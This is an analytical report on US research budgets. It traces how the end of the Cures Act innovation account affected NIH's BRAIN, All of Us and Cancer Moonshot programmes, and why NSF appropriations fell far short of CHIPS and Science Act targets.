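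*Dedicated FY 2027 funding for the All of Us Research Program* (Friends of All of Us Research Program, 2026), a letter to Congress from universities, patient groups and companies, puts the programme's 2023 budget at $541 million. If All of Us received all of the $419 million that the account provided for precision medicine that year, its base funding was the remaining $122 million. NIH expects All of Us to receive the same amount from annual appropriations in 2027, when the account will provide nothing. That would be 77 percent less than its 2023 budget.

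Most of the fall came by 2025. If the base stayed at $122 million throughout, the total was about $357 million in 2024 and $158 million in 2025. According to the letter, the 2026 total was 72 percent below the 2023 level, or about $151 million.

Congress may also have cut the base of All of Us in 2023, as it did with BRAIN. It had the same incentive, because the account's precision medicine payment rose by $269 million that year. Subtracting that payment from the programme's 2023 total gives its base for that year, but there is no matching figure for 2022 to compare it with. If Congress cut the base by 80 percent of the payment's increase, as it did with BRAIN, the base would have been about $337 million in 2022. The later figures are clearer and suggest that Congress replaced almost none of the money as the account's payments fell.

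All of Us responded by enrolling fewer people, collecting less data, and delaying plans to recruit a large group of children. NIH gave priority to keeping in touch with existing participants, protecting their data and samples, and supporting researchers who already use the database. A long-running health study has many such costs, which do not fall when recruitment slows. Samples have to stay frozen and records secure whether the budget is $541 million or $122 million, so cutting the total by three-quarters removes an even larger share of the money for new work.

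Other parts of NIH and two other federal agencies contributed about $106 million in 2026, which brought the year's resources to roughly $257 million. This shows that an agency can partly rescue a programme after dedicated funding ends. But the contributors chose what to pay for, such as recruiting particular groups or analysing samples for their own studies. NIH says the money does not permanently or fully replace what All of Us lost.

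### The Cancer Moonshot

The Moonshot was the first of the three large programmes to run out of scheduled money, receiving its final $216 million in 2023. The National Cancer Institute, which hosted it, then fared better than the institutes that ran BRAIN. The table uses Sekar's figures to compare, in millions of dollars, what each institute lost from the account in 2024 with what Congress added to its ordinary appropriation.

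| Institute | Change in account money | Change in ordinary appropriation | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | −216 | +123 | −93 |
| Neurological disorders and stroke | −139 | +20 | −119 |
| Mental health | −139 | +71 | −68 |

Congress replaced more than half of the cancer institute's loss in the first year and about a seventh of the neurology institute's. It also replaced about half of the mental health institute's loss, but it had directed that increase to the diagnosis, treatment and prevention of mental illness, which did little for BRAIN.

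The cancer institute's funding continued to recover as its ordinary appropriation reached $7,352 million in 2026, according to the *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, a group that represents social science associations. Without adjusting for inflation, the institute took three years to return to its 2023 level of $7,317 million, which had included the Moonshot money.

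Moonshot projects may not have kept their funding despite this recovery, since the institute could spend the increases on any cancer research. The Biden administration did not think ordinary appropriations were enough, and for 2025 it asked for $1,448 million in new mandatory funding for the Moonshot, more than six times the account's last payment, plus $742 million in discretionary funding. Congress provided no new mandatory funding, and its full-year stopgap kept the cancer institute's funding at the 2024 level.

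The Moonshot still existed in November 2024, when Robert Aderholt, the chairman of a House subcommittee, asked NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, at a hearing about the future of the Moonshot, BRAIN and All of Us. She said that letting any of them end would be "extremely unfortunate". When he pressed her on whether she was committed to them, she called them a high priority but said that NIH would face very difficult decisions if its budget stayed flat. Aderholt's subcommittee writes NIH's spending bill in the House, so it was better placed than she was to provide the money he was asking her to find.

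### The first budget without the account

The account expired on September 30, 2026. That June, the House Appropriations Committee approved a fiscal year 2027 bill with $47.3 billion for NIH, not counting the separate health research agency housed within it. This is $100 million more than in 2026 and over $5 billion more than the President requested. The bill contains no direct Cures Act funding, according to the committee Democrats' summary, *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*.

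For NIH as a whole, the House bill more than makes up for the loss of the account. The lines in COSSA's table for the institutes and the director's office add up to about $333 million more than in 2026. NIH's total rises by only $100 million, and the loss of the account's $226 million explains nearly all of the difference. House appropriators fit this increase within their ordinary spending limits, in a bill that the committee's Democrats say cuts its overall total by 9 percent.

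The programmes that depended on the account may get little of the increase. The cancer institute gains $110 million, the most of any institute, three years after its last payment from the account. The neurology institute gains $62 million and the mental health institute nothing. Giving the neurology institute's whole increase to BRAIN would replace less than a third of the $195 million BRAIN received from the account in 2026. The director's office, which pays for All of Us, gains about $38 million, but NIH's projection of $122 million for the database includes no share of that.

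With a flat base, BRAIN would have $234 million in 2027, 45 percent less than the year before. In March 2026, 150 organizations asked Congress to give it $468 million, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. That was BRAIN's base in 2022, so the largest campaign for BRAIN was asking Congress to undo a cut it had made three years earlier. Supporters of All of Us asked for close to the $541 million it had in 2023. The administration had proposed $113.8 million, which the supporters feared would cover little beyond keeping the existing data and samples safe.

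The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its bill much later, on November 16, six and a half weeks into the fiscal year, and the two chambers still had to agree on a final bill. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* lists $209.9 billion in base discretionary funding, in line with the subcommittee's allocation. Any replacement for BRAIN's $195 million now has to fit within that total, alongside funding for job training, schools and public health.

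### Whether the programmes could have planned for it

One defence of the account is that nobody had reason to be surprised when its payments fell and then ended. The 2016 law listed every payment, and NIH says in its explanation of BRAIN's budget that the drops in Cures Act money were "determined in advance". Alice Luo Clayton, a former senior science adviser to BRAIN who now runs a brain research foundation, told The Transmitter that the end of the money was not a surprise. Christopher Rozell, an engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said in 2024 that the funding was meant to support ten years of development and that neuroscientists had failed to discuss what should come afterwards.

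This is fair for the account's own payments, but the law did not schedule the cut in BRAIN's base. In 2022 a careful reader could have added the $172 million due from the account in 2024 to the existing base of $468 million and expected BRAIN to have $640 million in 2024, but it had $402 million. The President and a Senate committee had also proposed keeping BRAIN at $680 million, so it was reasonable for a researcher to wait for a grant in early 2024.

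NIH could have softened the fall by saving some of the 2023 payment for later, since the account's money never expired. If NIH had spread BRAIN's funding evenly from 2023 to 2026, the program would have had $458 million a year. That would have spared applicants the sudden drop of 2024, but it would still have been a quarter less than BRAIN had in 2022. Saving this much would also have meant cutting BRAIN's spending in 2023, the year of its largest budget, and leaving a large unspent balance that appropriators might have noticed.

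A stronger defence of the account is that its programmes might have received even less without it, which is very likely true for All of Us. The account provided $1,455 million for precision medicine over ten years, and NIH calls the money instrumental in building the programme's database, group of volunteers and store of samples. Congress has since given All of Us $122 million a year from ordinary appropriations, which would probably not have been enough to build a study of this size. The volunteers' data also remain useful after the money has gone.

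The cancer institute probably gained overall too. It received $1.8 billion for the Moonshot over seven years, and Congress then restored its funding to the earlier level within three years. But cancer research has strong support in Congress, and the institute might have won much of that money through regular appropriations.

Whether BRAIN gained from the account depends on the period. By the end of 2022 the account had paid it $603 million, and its base funding that year was still three times the account's payment. After the base was cut in 2023, the lost base funding cancelled out everything the account paid from then on. Over the full ten years BRAIN received $1,511 million from the account and lost $948 million in base funding compared with the 2022 level, a net gain of $563 million. The account has now stopped paying, and the base is still $234 million a year below its 2022 level. If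 Congress leaves it there, then during fiscal year 2029 the accumulated loss will exceed everything BRAIN received from the account.

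## The gap between NSF's authorized and actual budgets

Congress appropriated all the money the Cures Act had scheduled for NIH, but it gave NSF far less than the CHIPS and Science Act authorized. The act's targets for fiscal years 2023 to 2026 total $62.1 billion, and Congress appropriated $36.7 billion. The shortfall of about $25 billion is more than five times what the NIH Innovation Account paid out in ten years.

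### What section 10303 did

Section 10303 of the act lists how much Congress may appropriate to NSF in each of five fiscal years, rising from $11.9 billion in 2023 to $18.9 billion in 2027. NSF's budget was $8.9 billion in 2022, the year Congress passed the act, so the authorized amount was about a third higher than that in the first year and more than double it by the fifth.

The section authorizes appropriations but provides no money. Unlike the Cures Act, it created no account and no exemption from spending limits, so any increase for NSF had to fit within its appropriations subcommittee's allocation. The same act did appropriate money for the semiconductor industry.

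The National Science Foundation's *NSF Authorizations and Other Reports* breaks down each year's target by NSF's six appropriations accounts, with separate sums for a few programmes. The 2024 target included $12.05 billion for research, most of it with no more specific purpose, though $3.35 billion was for a new technology directorate. It also included $2.5 billion for science education, of which $454 million was for graduate research fellowships.

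### Targets, requests and appropriations

The table compares the targets with what presidents requested and what Congress appropriated, in millions of dollars. The requests and appropriations come from the National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Target | President's request | Appropriation | Shortfall against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11,897 | 10,492 | 9,877 | 17% |
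| 2024 | 15,647 | 11,355 | 9,060 | 42% |
| 2025 | 16,707 | 10,183 | 9,060 | 46% |
| 2026 | 17,832 | 3,903 | 8,750 | 51% |
| 2027 | 18,919 | 3,963 | Not settled | – |

The 2023 appropriation includes $1,038 million of supplemental money from a disaster relief law. About four-fifths of it went to research and the rest to education. NSF's regular budget was $8,839 million, 26 percent below the target. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*, the supplemental money accounted for NSF's entire increase that year. Without it, NSF's budget would have fallen slightly in the first year of a schedule that called for rapid growth.

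The 2025 figure includes the $234 million for construction that President Trump cancelled. Leaving it out lowers the appropriation to $8,826 million and raises the shortfall to 47 percent.

No president asked for the full target either. The 2023 request came out before the act passed. After signing the act, President Biden asked for 27 percent less than the target for 2024 and 39 percent less for 2025. Congress gave NSF less than he requested both times.

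The annual gap grew from $2.0 billion in 2023 to $9.1 billion in 2026. Rising targets account for about five-sixths of that growth, and the fall in NSF's appropriation accounts for the rest.

NSF could probably have used some of the missing money quickly. The Federation of American Scientists notes that in 2020 NSF turned down more than 4,000 proposals that reviewers had rated "Very Good" or better, and that funding them would have cost $3.9 billion. A backlog of that size could have absorbed the whole 2023 gap but not the $6.6 billion gap of 2024, so meeting the later targets would have required many more good proposals or larger grants.

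### The trend after inflation

The Congressional Research Service has converted NSF's budgets into 2023 dollars. Excluding the 2023 supplement, NSF's funding on this measure peaked at $9.50 billion in 2020 and fell every year afterwards, to $8.64 billion in 2025, only $195 million more than in 2003.

By the same price index, the 2026 appropriation is worth about $8.17 billion in 2023 dollars, 14 percent below the 2020 peak and the lowest level since 2006. The index relies on a forecast of 2026 prices, but an ordinary forecasting error would not change these comparisons much. The 2027 target is worth $17.3 billion in the same dollars, 82 percent above the peak.

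### Shortfalls, cuts and the 2026 budget

NSF's shortfall is the gap between its appropriation and its authorized target, which can grow or shrink independently of any cut from the agency's previous funding. In 2025 NSF's appropriation stayed the same, but its shortfall widened from 42 to 46 percent because the target rose by $1.1 billion.

In 2024 NSF's budget was cut and also fell short of the authorized amount. Its regular appropriation rose by $221 million, but Congress did not repeat the 2023 supplement, so the total fell by $817 million, or 8 percent. The difference matters to researchers because a cut takes away money that laboratories and grant programmes have been relying on, while a shortfall mostly means that NSF never makes grants it might have made, and the people who would have received them may never find out.

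The 2026 budget looks like a failure or a success depending on the comparison.

| Comparison | Amount (millions of dollars) | NSF's $8,750 million is |
|---|---|---|
| Section 10303 target | 17,832 | 51% lower |
| 2025 appropriation | 9,060 | 3.4% lower |
| 2025 appropriation without the cancelled money | 8,826 | 0.9% lower |
| President's 2026 request | 3,903 | 124% higher |

President Trump asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 57 percent, or $5.2 billion. Congress cut it by $310 million, about 6 percent of the reduction he proposed. The House committee's $7.0 billion bill would have made about 40 percent of the President's cut, but the final law was much closer to the Senate committee's $9.0 billion. NSF's supporters should see the result as "a significant win", according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026).

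Congress gave NSF's research account $7,176.5 million in 2026, the same as in 2024 and 2025. COSSA lists a 14 percent cut to research, but its 2025 figure also includes the whole education account. The cuts were to science education, which lost $234 million, and NSF's running costs, which lost $93 million. Construction gained $17 million compared with the 2025 appropriation.

NSF's research appropriation was the same three years in a row, which suggests that appropriators started from the previous year's budget and paid little attention to the target ($13.8 billion for research in 2026). Congress did protect NSF from a very large cut, but there is little sign that it did so because of section 10303.

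### The gap inside NSF

The shortfall was uneven across NSF's accounts. These are the four largest in 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Account | Target | Appropriation | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 13,800 | 7,177 | 48% |
| Science education | 2,850 | 938 | 67% |
| Running costs | 770 | 355 | 54% |
| Large facilities construction | 372 | 251 | 33% |

The Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) had the most ambitious target within the research account. NSF set it up in March 2022 to help turn research into usable technology, and the CHIPS and Science Act gave it a basis in law a few months later. It was NSF's first new directorate in more than 30 years, according to *IMHO* (Widder, 2026), an opinion piece by a longtime advocate for NSF. TIP began with programmes from elsewhere in the agency that had been worth $369 million in 2021.

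Congress usually appropriates research money as a lump sum and leaves NSF to divide it. TIP's actual funding therefore depended on NSF's decisions as well as on the total from Congress. Amounts in the table are again in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | TIP target | TIP funding | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,500 | 880 | 41% |
| 2024 | 3,350 | 618 | 82% |
| 2025 | 3,550 | 618 | 83% |
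| 2026 | 3,800 | 901 | 76% |

TIP's target more than doubled in 2024, which accounted for about half of the increase in NSF's overall target that year, but TIP's funding fell by 30 percent. The directorate had been planning for rapid growth and had to cut back in its second full year.

NSF met some smaller targets. In 2023 it fully funded the $55 million target for mid-sized research equipment and facilities. CyberCorps, which gives scholarships to students who agree to work in government cybersecurity, received $86 million against a target of $70 million. It probably helped that CyberCorps already had a budget and supporters before the act. But a new fellowship for scientists starting companies had received only $10 million by 2024 of the $125 million authorized over five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific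 Competitiveness*. New centres for education research had received nothing.

In 2026 TIP grew again, this time at the expense of other research. Widder finds that NSF's current plan gives TIP $283 million, or 46 percent, more than the 2024 budget did, while the total for research is unchanged. The six older directorates, which cover fields such as biology, engineering and computing, together lost $860 million, or 16 percent. The social sciences lost 40 percent and biology 27 percent.

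TIP was the only directorate that grew, but its gain explains only about a third of those losses. Most of the rest went to programmes that span several fields, administrative support for research, and polar science.

Congress had tried to prevent such large shifts. In the explanation accompanying the 2026 law, it told NSF to spread money equitably and said no directorate should fall more than 5 percent below its 2024 level. By Widder's count, all six older directorates fell by more than that.

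A law that authorizes a new research programme without funding it can leave existing programmes worse off. The CHIPS and Science Act gave NSF a new mission with its own budget target, but once NSF's total budget stopped growing, the agency could expand that mission only by taking money from other work. Its older directorates lost base funding even though no dedicated money had arrived, whereas the BRAIN Initiative lost base funding when it received a large payment from a dedicated account.

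### The Office of Science and NIST

The CHIPS and Science Act also set funding targets for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Energy Department's Office of Science. The Office of Science is the largest federal funder of the physical sciences. NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards, including some for artificial intelligence.

Together with NSF, they had targets totaling $22.4 billion in 2023 and received $19.6 billion, the Federation of American Scientists calculates. NSF had just over half of the combined target but about three-quarters of the shortfall.

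The Office of Science received $802 million less than its target in 2023, a shortfall of 9 percent. It got a modest increase in 2024, but President Biden's request for 2025 would still have left it $1.5 billion short.

NIST's 2023 funding was $103 million above its target only because it included $395 million of earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects. These paid mainly for construction. The total also included $27 million of supplemental money. Without the earmarks, NIST had $1.3 billion and was 19 percent below its target, a slightly larger percentage shortfall than NSF's that year.

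In 2024 earmarks again took up a substantial part of NIST's budget, and its main laboratory programmes lost nearly $100 million. An agency's budget can thus reach its overall target even if Congress underfunds the research the target was meant to support. Checking whether Congress has kept a funding commitment therefore requires each programme's budget as well as the total.

By 2024 the combined gap had grown to more than $8 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists. NSF accounted for $6.6 billion of it, and the other two agencies for roughly $1.5 billion. NSF's shortfall was 42 percent of its target, compared with about 13 percent for the other two agencies together.

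NSF's larger shortfall partly reflects its more ambitious target, which rose by 32 percent between 2023 and 2024, while the other two agencies' targets together rose by only about 6 percent. Even if Congress had given all three agencies the same percentage increase, NSF would have fallen much further short of its target than the others. The shortfall therefore does not mean that Congress valued NSF so much less.

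### The 2027 bills

Fiscal year 2027 is the last year with a target under section 10303. President Trump asked for $3.96 billion in discretionary money, 55 percent less than in 2026, plus $900 million in mandatory money to build an Antarctic research ship. With that budget, the National Science Foundation expected to make 2,100 research grants, down from an estimated 5,800 in 2025. It would have funded 7 percent of research proposals, down from 18 percent.

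The House Appropriations Committee approved $7.0 billion for NSF for fiscal year 2027 by 32 votes to 28 on May 13, 2026, according to O'Toole's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*. This is 20 percent less than in 2026. COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) shows research funding falling by only 10 percent, to $6.4 billion, but the bill also moves science education into the research account. Compared with the 2026 total for research and science education, the cut is 21 percent.

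Six months later, on November 12, Senate appropriators published a draft bill that would give NSF $8.8 billion, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) describes this as a modest increase. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) labelled the text a draft for markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

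The House and Senate are still negotiating, and the current stopgap expires on December 11, as the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* explains. The House figure would leave NSF 63 percent below its target, and the Senate figure would leave it about 53 percent below. Extending 2026 funding for the whole year would leave it 54 percent below. Any of these shortfalls would be the largest since the act passed.

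The Coalition for National Science Funding and other science groups want $9.9 billion for NSF in 2027, according to the American Institute of Physics. That would narrowly be NSF's largest budget ever, before adjusting for inflation, but still 48 percent below the amount Congress authorized.

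## Why authorized levels did not raise appropriations

In the House, the Science Committee drafts NSF's authorizations, but an Appropriations subcommittee decides what the agency gets. The Science Committee could back a target of $15.6 billion for 2024 without cutting anything, while the subcommittee had to fit NSF into a bill that also pays for the FBI, federal prisons, weather forecasting and NASA.

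### Targets from committees without money

The Congressional Research Service's *Changes in the Purposes and Frequency of Authorizations of Appropriations* traces the practice of writing dollar amounts into authorizations to a contest between committees. In the early 1920s, both chambers concentrated control of spending bills in their Appropriations Committees. The other committees responded by putting amounts into their own laws, hoping to influence appropriations. By one estimate, more than 100 laws included such amounts in 1937.

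An authorized amount can limit appropriations but cannot require Congress to increase them, because it sets a maximum and no minimum. In 2024, appropriators gave NSF $6.6 billion less than the maximum, so the limit did not constrain them.

A target can also have less effect if it is set late in the budget process. In August 2007, President George W. Bush signed the America COMPETES Act, an earlier law with rising targets for NSF. Congress had already held much of its debate on the 2008 budget. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress largely ignored the new law's priorities in its 2008 appropriations.

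### What the 2024 target would have cost other agencies

In fiscal year 2024 NSF received $9,060 million, $6,587 million short of its target. *Overview of FY2024 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (James 2024) puts the whole bill at $83.5 billion, of which $74.5 billion went to agencies other than NSF. To meet NSF's target without raising the total, Congress would have had to cut those agencies' budgets by an average of 8.8 percent.

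| Recipient | 2024 appropriation (billions of dollars) | Cut needed to meet NSF's target |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | 37.5 | 3.3 |
| NASA | 24.9 | 2.2 |
| Commerce Department | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| Smaller agencies | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The actual cuts would have been deeper, at 9.7 percent, because they would have had to come from the bill's nondefence spending. About $6.4 billion of the bill counted as defence spending, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2024 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2024*. Defence had its own spending cap that year, so cutting it would not have made room for NSF.

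Appropriators could also have concentrated the cuts in a few agencies. The gap was slightly larger than the budget of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the weather service, and about three-fifths of the FBI's. Each agency has its own supporters in Congress, and none of them had agreed to NSF's target.

House appropriators tried a smaller version of this trade. Their proposal for 2024 would have raised NSF's budget by $791 million, or 9 percent, in a bill whose total fell by 2.9 percent. To make room, they proposed cutting the Commerce Department by 13 percent and the Justice Department by 5 percent, among other reductions. The increase would have closed only 12 percent of the gap between NSF's regular 2023 budget and the 2024 target. The final law gave Commerce and Justice more than the House had proposed, and gave NSF $570 million less.

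The other way to meet the target was to give the subcommittee a larger allocation. Its nondefence allocation was $60.2 billion, less than the bill's spending because appropriators can count certain savings, such as cancelled balances from earlier years, against the total. Adding $6.6 billion would have raised the allocation by 11 percent and required taking the money from the subcommittees that fund health, housing, transport and other programmes. NIH's Innovation Account was exempt from this competition and received its scheduled $407 million.

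### The caps of 2024 and 2025

The Fiscal Responsibility Act became law in June 2023, ten months after the CHIPS and Science Act. It limited nondefence funding to $704 billion in 2024 and $711 billion in 2025, according to the American Action Forum's *Highlights of the Fiscal Responsibility Act*. Both limits were below the 2023 nondefence level, while the defence limits were above the 2023 defence level, as the Congressional Research Service's *The FRA's Discretionary Spending Caps Under a CR* (2023) explains. Congress had therefore authorized a steep rise for NSF and then agreed to reduce the nondefence total that had to fund it.

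NSF's 2024 budget fell short of its target by less than 1 percent of the nondefence cap. NSF could have reached the target under the cap, but every extra dollar would have had to come from other nondefence programmes. In 2025 the cap rose by about $7 billion. NSF needed $7.6 billion more than its 2024 budget to reach its 2025 target, so even the entire nondefence increase would not have been enough.

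The subcommittee did not get a proportional share of that increase. In June 2024 House appropriators proposed a 2025 allocation effectively 2 percent below the 2024 level, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2025* (2024). Congress never passed the bill and extended 2024 funding instead.

Science did better than the other large parts of the 2024 bill. By James's figures, which leave out the 2023 supplements, appropriations fell by 2.6 percent for the Justice Department and 2.1 percent for the Commerce Department, but rose by 0.2 percent for the science agencies. The caps probably limited NSF's growth somewhat, since House and Senate appropriators had each proposed more for it than it received. But NSF's regular budget was also flat in 2023 and fell in 2026, both years without a statutory cap. A higher cap might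 have narrowed the $6.6 billion gap a little, but it seems unlikely to have closed it.

### Supplemental and emergency money

In 2023 Congress got around the subcommittee's limits by adding $1,038 million of supplemental money for NSF in another part of the same spending law, while leaving NSF's regular budget almost unchanged. Because this money was added to regular funding, it did not have to come from the regular budgets of NSF or the agencies it competes with.

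The method worked only if Congress repeated it each year, because the supplement did not become part of NSF's base funding. The Congressional Research Service leaves the supplement out of NSF's 2023 baseline. To keep the extra money in 2024, Congress would have had to take $1,038 million from other programmes under the new caps or find another exemption.

Emergency funding of any amount was effectively exempt from the caps. The Senate Appropriations Committee tried to use this exemption in July 2023, when it approved about $9.5 billion for NSF, including $420 million of research money that it labelled an emergency need. The final law contained $2.0 billion of emergency funding for the whole bill, so NSF had to compete for exempt money as well. NASA received $700 million of it, Justice Department agencies $866 million, and NSF $234 million for construction.

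Without the $234 million in emergency funding, NSF's 2024 budget would have been $13 million lower than its regular 2023 budget. Congress provided emergency funding again for 2025, but President Trump cancelled it.

The apparent size of the 2024 cut depends on how much of the supplement counts as part of NSF's 2023 budget. The House Appropriations Committee reports a cut of $479 million, which implies that it counted about $700 million of the supplement. Counting the whole supplement makes the cut $817 million.

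Congress had given NSF a much larger one-time sum in 2009, when a recession stimulus law provided $3.0 billion. That brought NSF's funding for the year to $9.5 billion, 30 percent above its target under the America COMPETES Act. In 2010 NSF returned to its regular budget, which was 15 percent below that year's target.

### Three earlier schedules

Congress had set rising targets for NSF three times in the twenty years before the CHIPS and Science Act. The National Science Foundation Authorization Act of 2002 would have roughly doubled the agency's budget in five years. The America COMPETES Act of 2007 and its 2010 renewal each covered three years. The table compares the targets in these acts with NSF's regular appropriations, in millions of dollars. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service and exclude the 2009 stimulus.

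| Law | Fiscal years | Total of targets | Total appropriated | Shortfall in first year | Shortfall in last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 act | 2003–2007 | 37,664 | 27,873 | 4% | 40% |
| 2007 act | 2008–2010 | 22,058 | 19,492 | 7% | 15% |
| 2010 act | 2011–2013 | 23,524 | 20,723 | 8% | 17% |

NSF received less than its authorized level in all eleven years, and under each law the gap was larger at the end than at the beginning. The worst shortfall came under the 2002 act, which raised the authorized level to $9,839 million by 2007. For that year President Bush, who had signed the act, requested $6,020 million, and Congress provided $5,890 million. The caps in the Budget Control Act of 2011 cannot have caused this shortfall, because it came four years before that law.

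Presidential support did not bring appropriations up to authorized levels either. For 2011, President Obama requested $7,424 million for NSF. Months later, the 2010 act authorized exactly that amount, so the authorizing committees probably took their figure from his request. Congress appropriated $618 million less. For 2012, he requested almost the full authorized amount, and Congress again fell well short of it.

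The COMPETES laws grew out of a campaign to double federal spending on the physical sciences and engineering. In 2005 Senators Lamar Alexander and Jeff Bingaman asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how the United States could stay competitive. The Academies' report recommended raising spending on basic research by 10 percent a year for seven years, ideally with money from existing programmes that Congress would choose.

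The Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of Efforts to Double Federal Funding for Physical Sciences* tracks the combined budgets of NSF, the Energy Department's Office of Science and the main research accounts of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The 2007 act set a pace that would have doubled these budgets in seven years. By 2010, appropriations were on pace to double them in twelve, so Congress set a slower, eleven-year pace in the 2010 act. NSF's new target for 2011 was 9 percent lower than its old target for 2010. Appropriations then fell slightly, and by 2013 doubling the budgets would have taken more than 22 years at the actual pace.

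Some supporters eventually gave up on doubling. A 2015 House bill to renew the COMPETES laws called instead for "sustained, predictable" funding. Opponents had argued mainly that the country could not afford the increases, and some thought scarce money led scientists to write better proposals.

### Do authorizations influence appropriations?

The Congressional Research Service compared past authorizations for NSF and NASA with the appropriations that followed. It found that one-year authorizations were much closer to the amounts appropriated than multi-year authorizations were.

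From 1969 until the late 1980s, Congress usually authorized NSF's budget one year at a time. In 11 of the 12 cases where the authorization passed before the appropriation, NSF received less than the authorized sum, by an average of almost 7 percent. From 1961 to 1981, NASA's appropriations averaged less than 1 percent below its annual authorized levels and never differed from them by more than about 6 percent. When Congress later authorized NASA's budget for three years at once, the shortfall grew from 3 percent in 2011 to 12 percent in 2013.

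One explanation is that members may find it harder to ignore a sum they have just debated, with the current budget in mind, than a figure from four years earlier. Another is that authorizing committees working a few months ahead can guess what appropriators will provide. In that case, the authorized level would match the appropriation without having influenced it. The historical comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

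The size of the increase also matters. The next table extends the comparison to every multi-year schedule for NSF since 1988. It shows the average yearly growth in each schedule, measured from the budget of the year before it began, and the growth in NSF's regular appropriations.

| Years with targets | Growth called for | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–1993 | 15% | 10% |
| 1998–2000 | 6% | 6% |
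| 2003–2007 | 15% | 4% |
| 2008–2010 | 11% | 5% |
| 2011–2013 | 6% | 0% |
| 2023–2027 | 16% | 0% (to 2026) |

Only the schedule for 1998 to 2000 came close to succeeding. It authorized modest growth, and in its last year NSF received slightly more than the target. But the 2010 act authorized about the same growth and appropriations did not grow, so a modest target does not guarantee that Congress will fund it.

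NSF has also gone for long periods without any authorized level, which allows a rough test. Between 1989 and 2026, its regular budget grew by an average of 4.4 percent a year in the 23 years that had multi-year targets and 4.3 percent in the 15 years that did not. After inflation, the averages are 2.0 and 2.1 percent. If targets had a large effect on appropriations, the averages should differ more.

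This test could still miss a real effect. Congress may be more likely to set targets when it expects weak growth in research budgets, in which case equal growth in the two groups of years would mean the targets had helped. The groups also differ in economic conditions, spending limits and the parties in power. With only six schedules, one unusual period, such as the rapid growth of 2001 and 2002, can change the result.

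*Legislative Gridlock and Policymaking Through the Appropriations Process* uses the number of words in a law to measure how much policy it makes. It compares this with the "gridlock interval", the range of existing policies that Congress cannot change because a group that can block bills prefers to keep them. As the interval widens, appropriations laws become longer, but authorization laws do not. The effect is strongest when a new majority has just taken control of a chamber.

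The likely reason is that Congress has to pass appropriations to keep the government open but can delay authorizations. In a divided Congress, members who want to change policy therefore have more reason to work through the appropriators. This would leave the authorizing committees with less influence in general, although a word count does not measure whether a higher authorized amount leads to a larger appropriation.

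Expired authorizations are more direct evidence that Congress can fund programmes without a current authorization. The Congressional Budget Office linked $461 billion of appropriations for 2022 to 422 lapsed authorizations of appropriations. It describes such authorizations as "guidance" for later decisions. *Proposals to Address Unauthorized Appropriations Would Likely Do More Harm Than Good*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, points out that when an authorization of appropriations lapses, the law that created the programme usually remains in force, and the appropriation is still a legal instruction to spend the money. NSF's authorized funding levels ran out after 2013, and its budget grew by 28 percent over the next nine years.

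Nobody can observe what NSF would have received after 2022 without the CHIPS and Science Act. Its budget might have been the same, or appropriators might have cut it more deeply in 2024 and accepted more of President Trump's proposed cut in 2026. A good comparison would be a similar agency with the same supporters and subcommittee but no funding targets, and none exists. The wider 2026 budget is a weak substitute. Congress also rejected deep cuts to many programmes outside the act, and most of the year's spending laws stayed close to 2025 levels, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Tight 2026 Non-Defense Funding Rejects Trump's Proposed Deep Cuts*. The act is therefore not needed to explain why NSF avoided a deep cut that year.

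### What authorizations can still do

Authorizations can create programmes that appropriators later fund, which is the best argument for them. The 2007 COMPETES act set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which supports risky energy research, and authorized $300 million for 2008. Congress appropriated nothing that year. ARPA-E received $15 million in regular appropriations and $389 million from the stimulus law in 2009, but no regular appropriation in 2010. From 2011 to 2013 it received $705 million, about three-quarters of the authorized amount, according to the Congressional Research Service's *America COMPETES Acts* (2014).

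One-time money also led to a regular budget at ARPA-E. The stimulus paid to start the agency, and by 2011 ending its funding would have meant laying off staff and stopping projects. NSF's stimulus funding mostly expanded its existing work, so Congress could let that funding lapse without closing anything.

Most new programmes in the COMPETES laws fared worse. Two programmes to train science and mathematics teachers had combined targets of $276 million a year and received about $2 million. In 2010 Congress lowered their targets to $4 million and then appropriated nothing. A school mathematics programme received none of its $95 million target, and three energy education programmes went unfunded until the 2010 act abolished them.

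Existing programmes came much closer to their targets. NSF's programme for states that win few research grants had a target of $120.0 million in 2008 and received exactly that, and it stayed within 1 percent of its target for the next two years. It already had a budget, and many states benefited from it, so it might have received the same sums without the law.

Authorizations can also set priorities within a budget. The CHIPS and Science Act listed ten key technology areas, including artificial intelligence and quantum science. When the Trump administration proposed cutting NSF by 57 percent in 2026, it still asked for small increases in those two fields. But it had its own reasons to favour them, and it proposed deep cuts in biotechnology and advanced manufacturing, which are also on the list.

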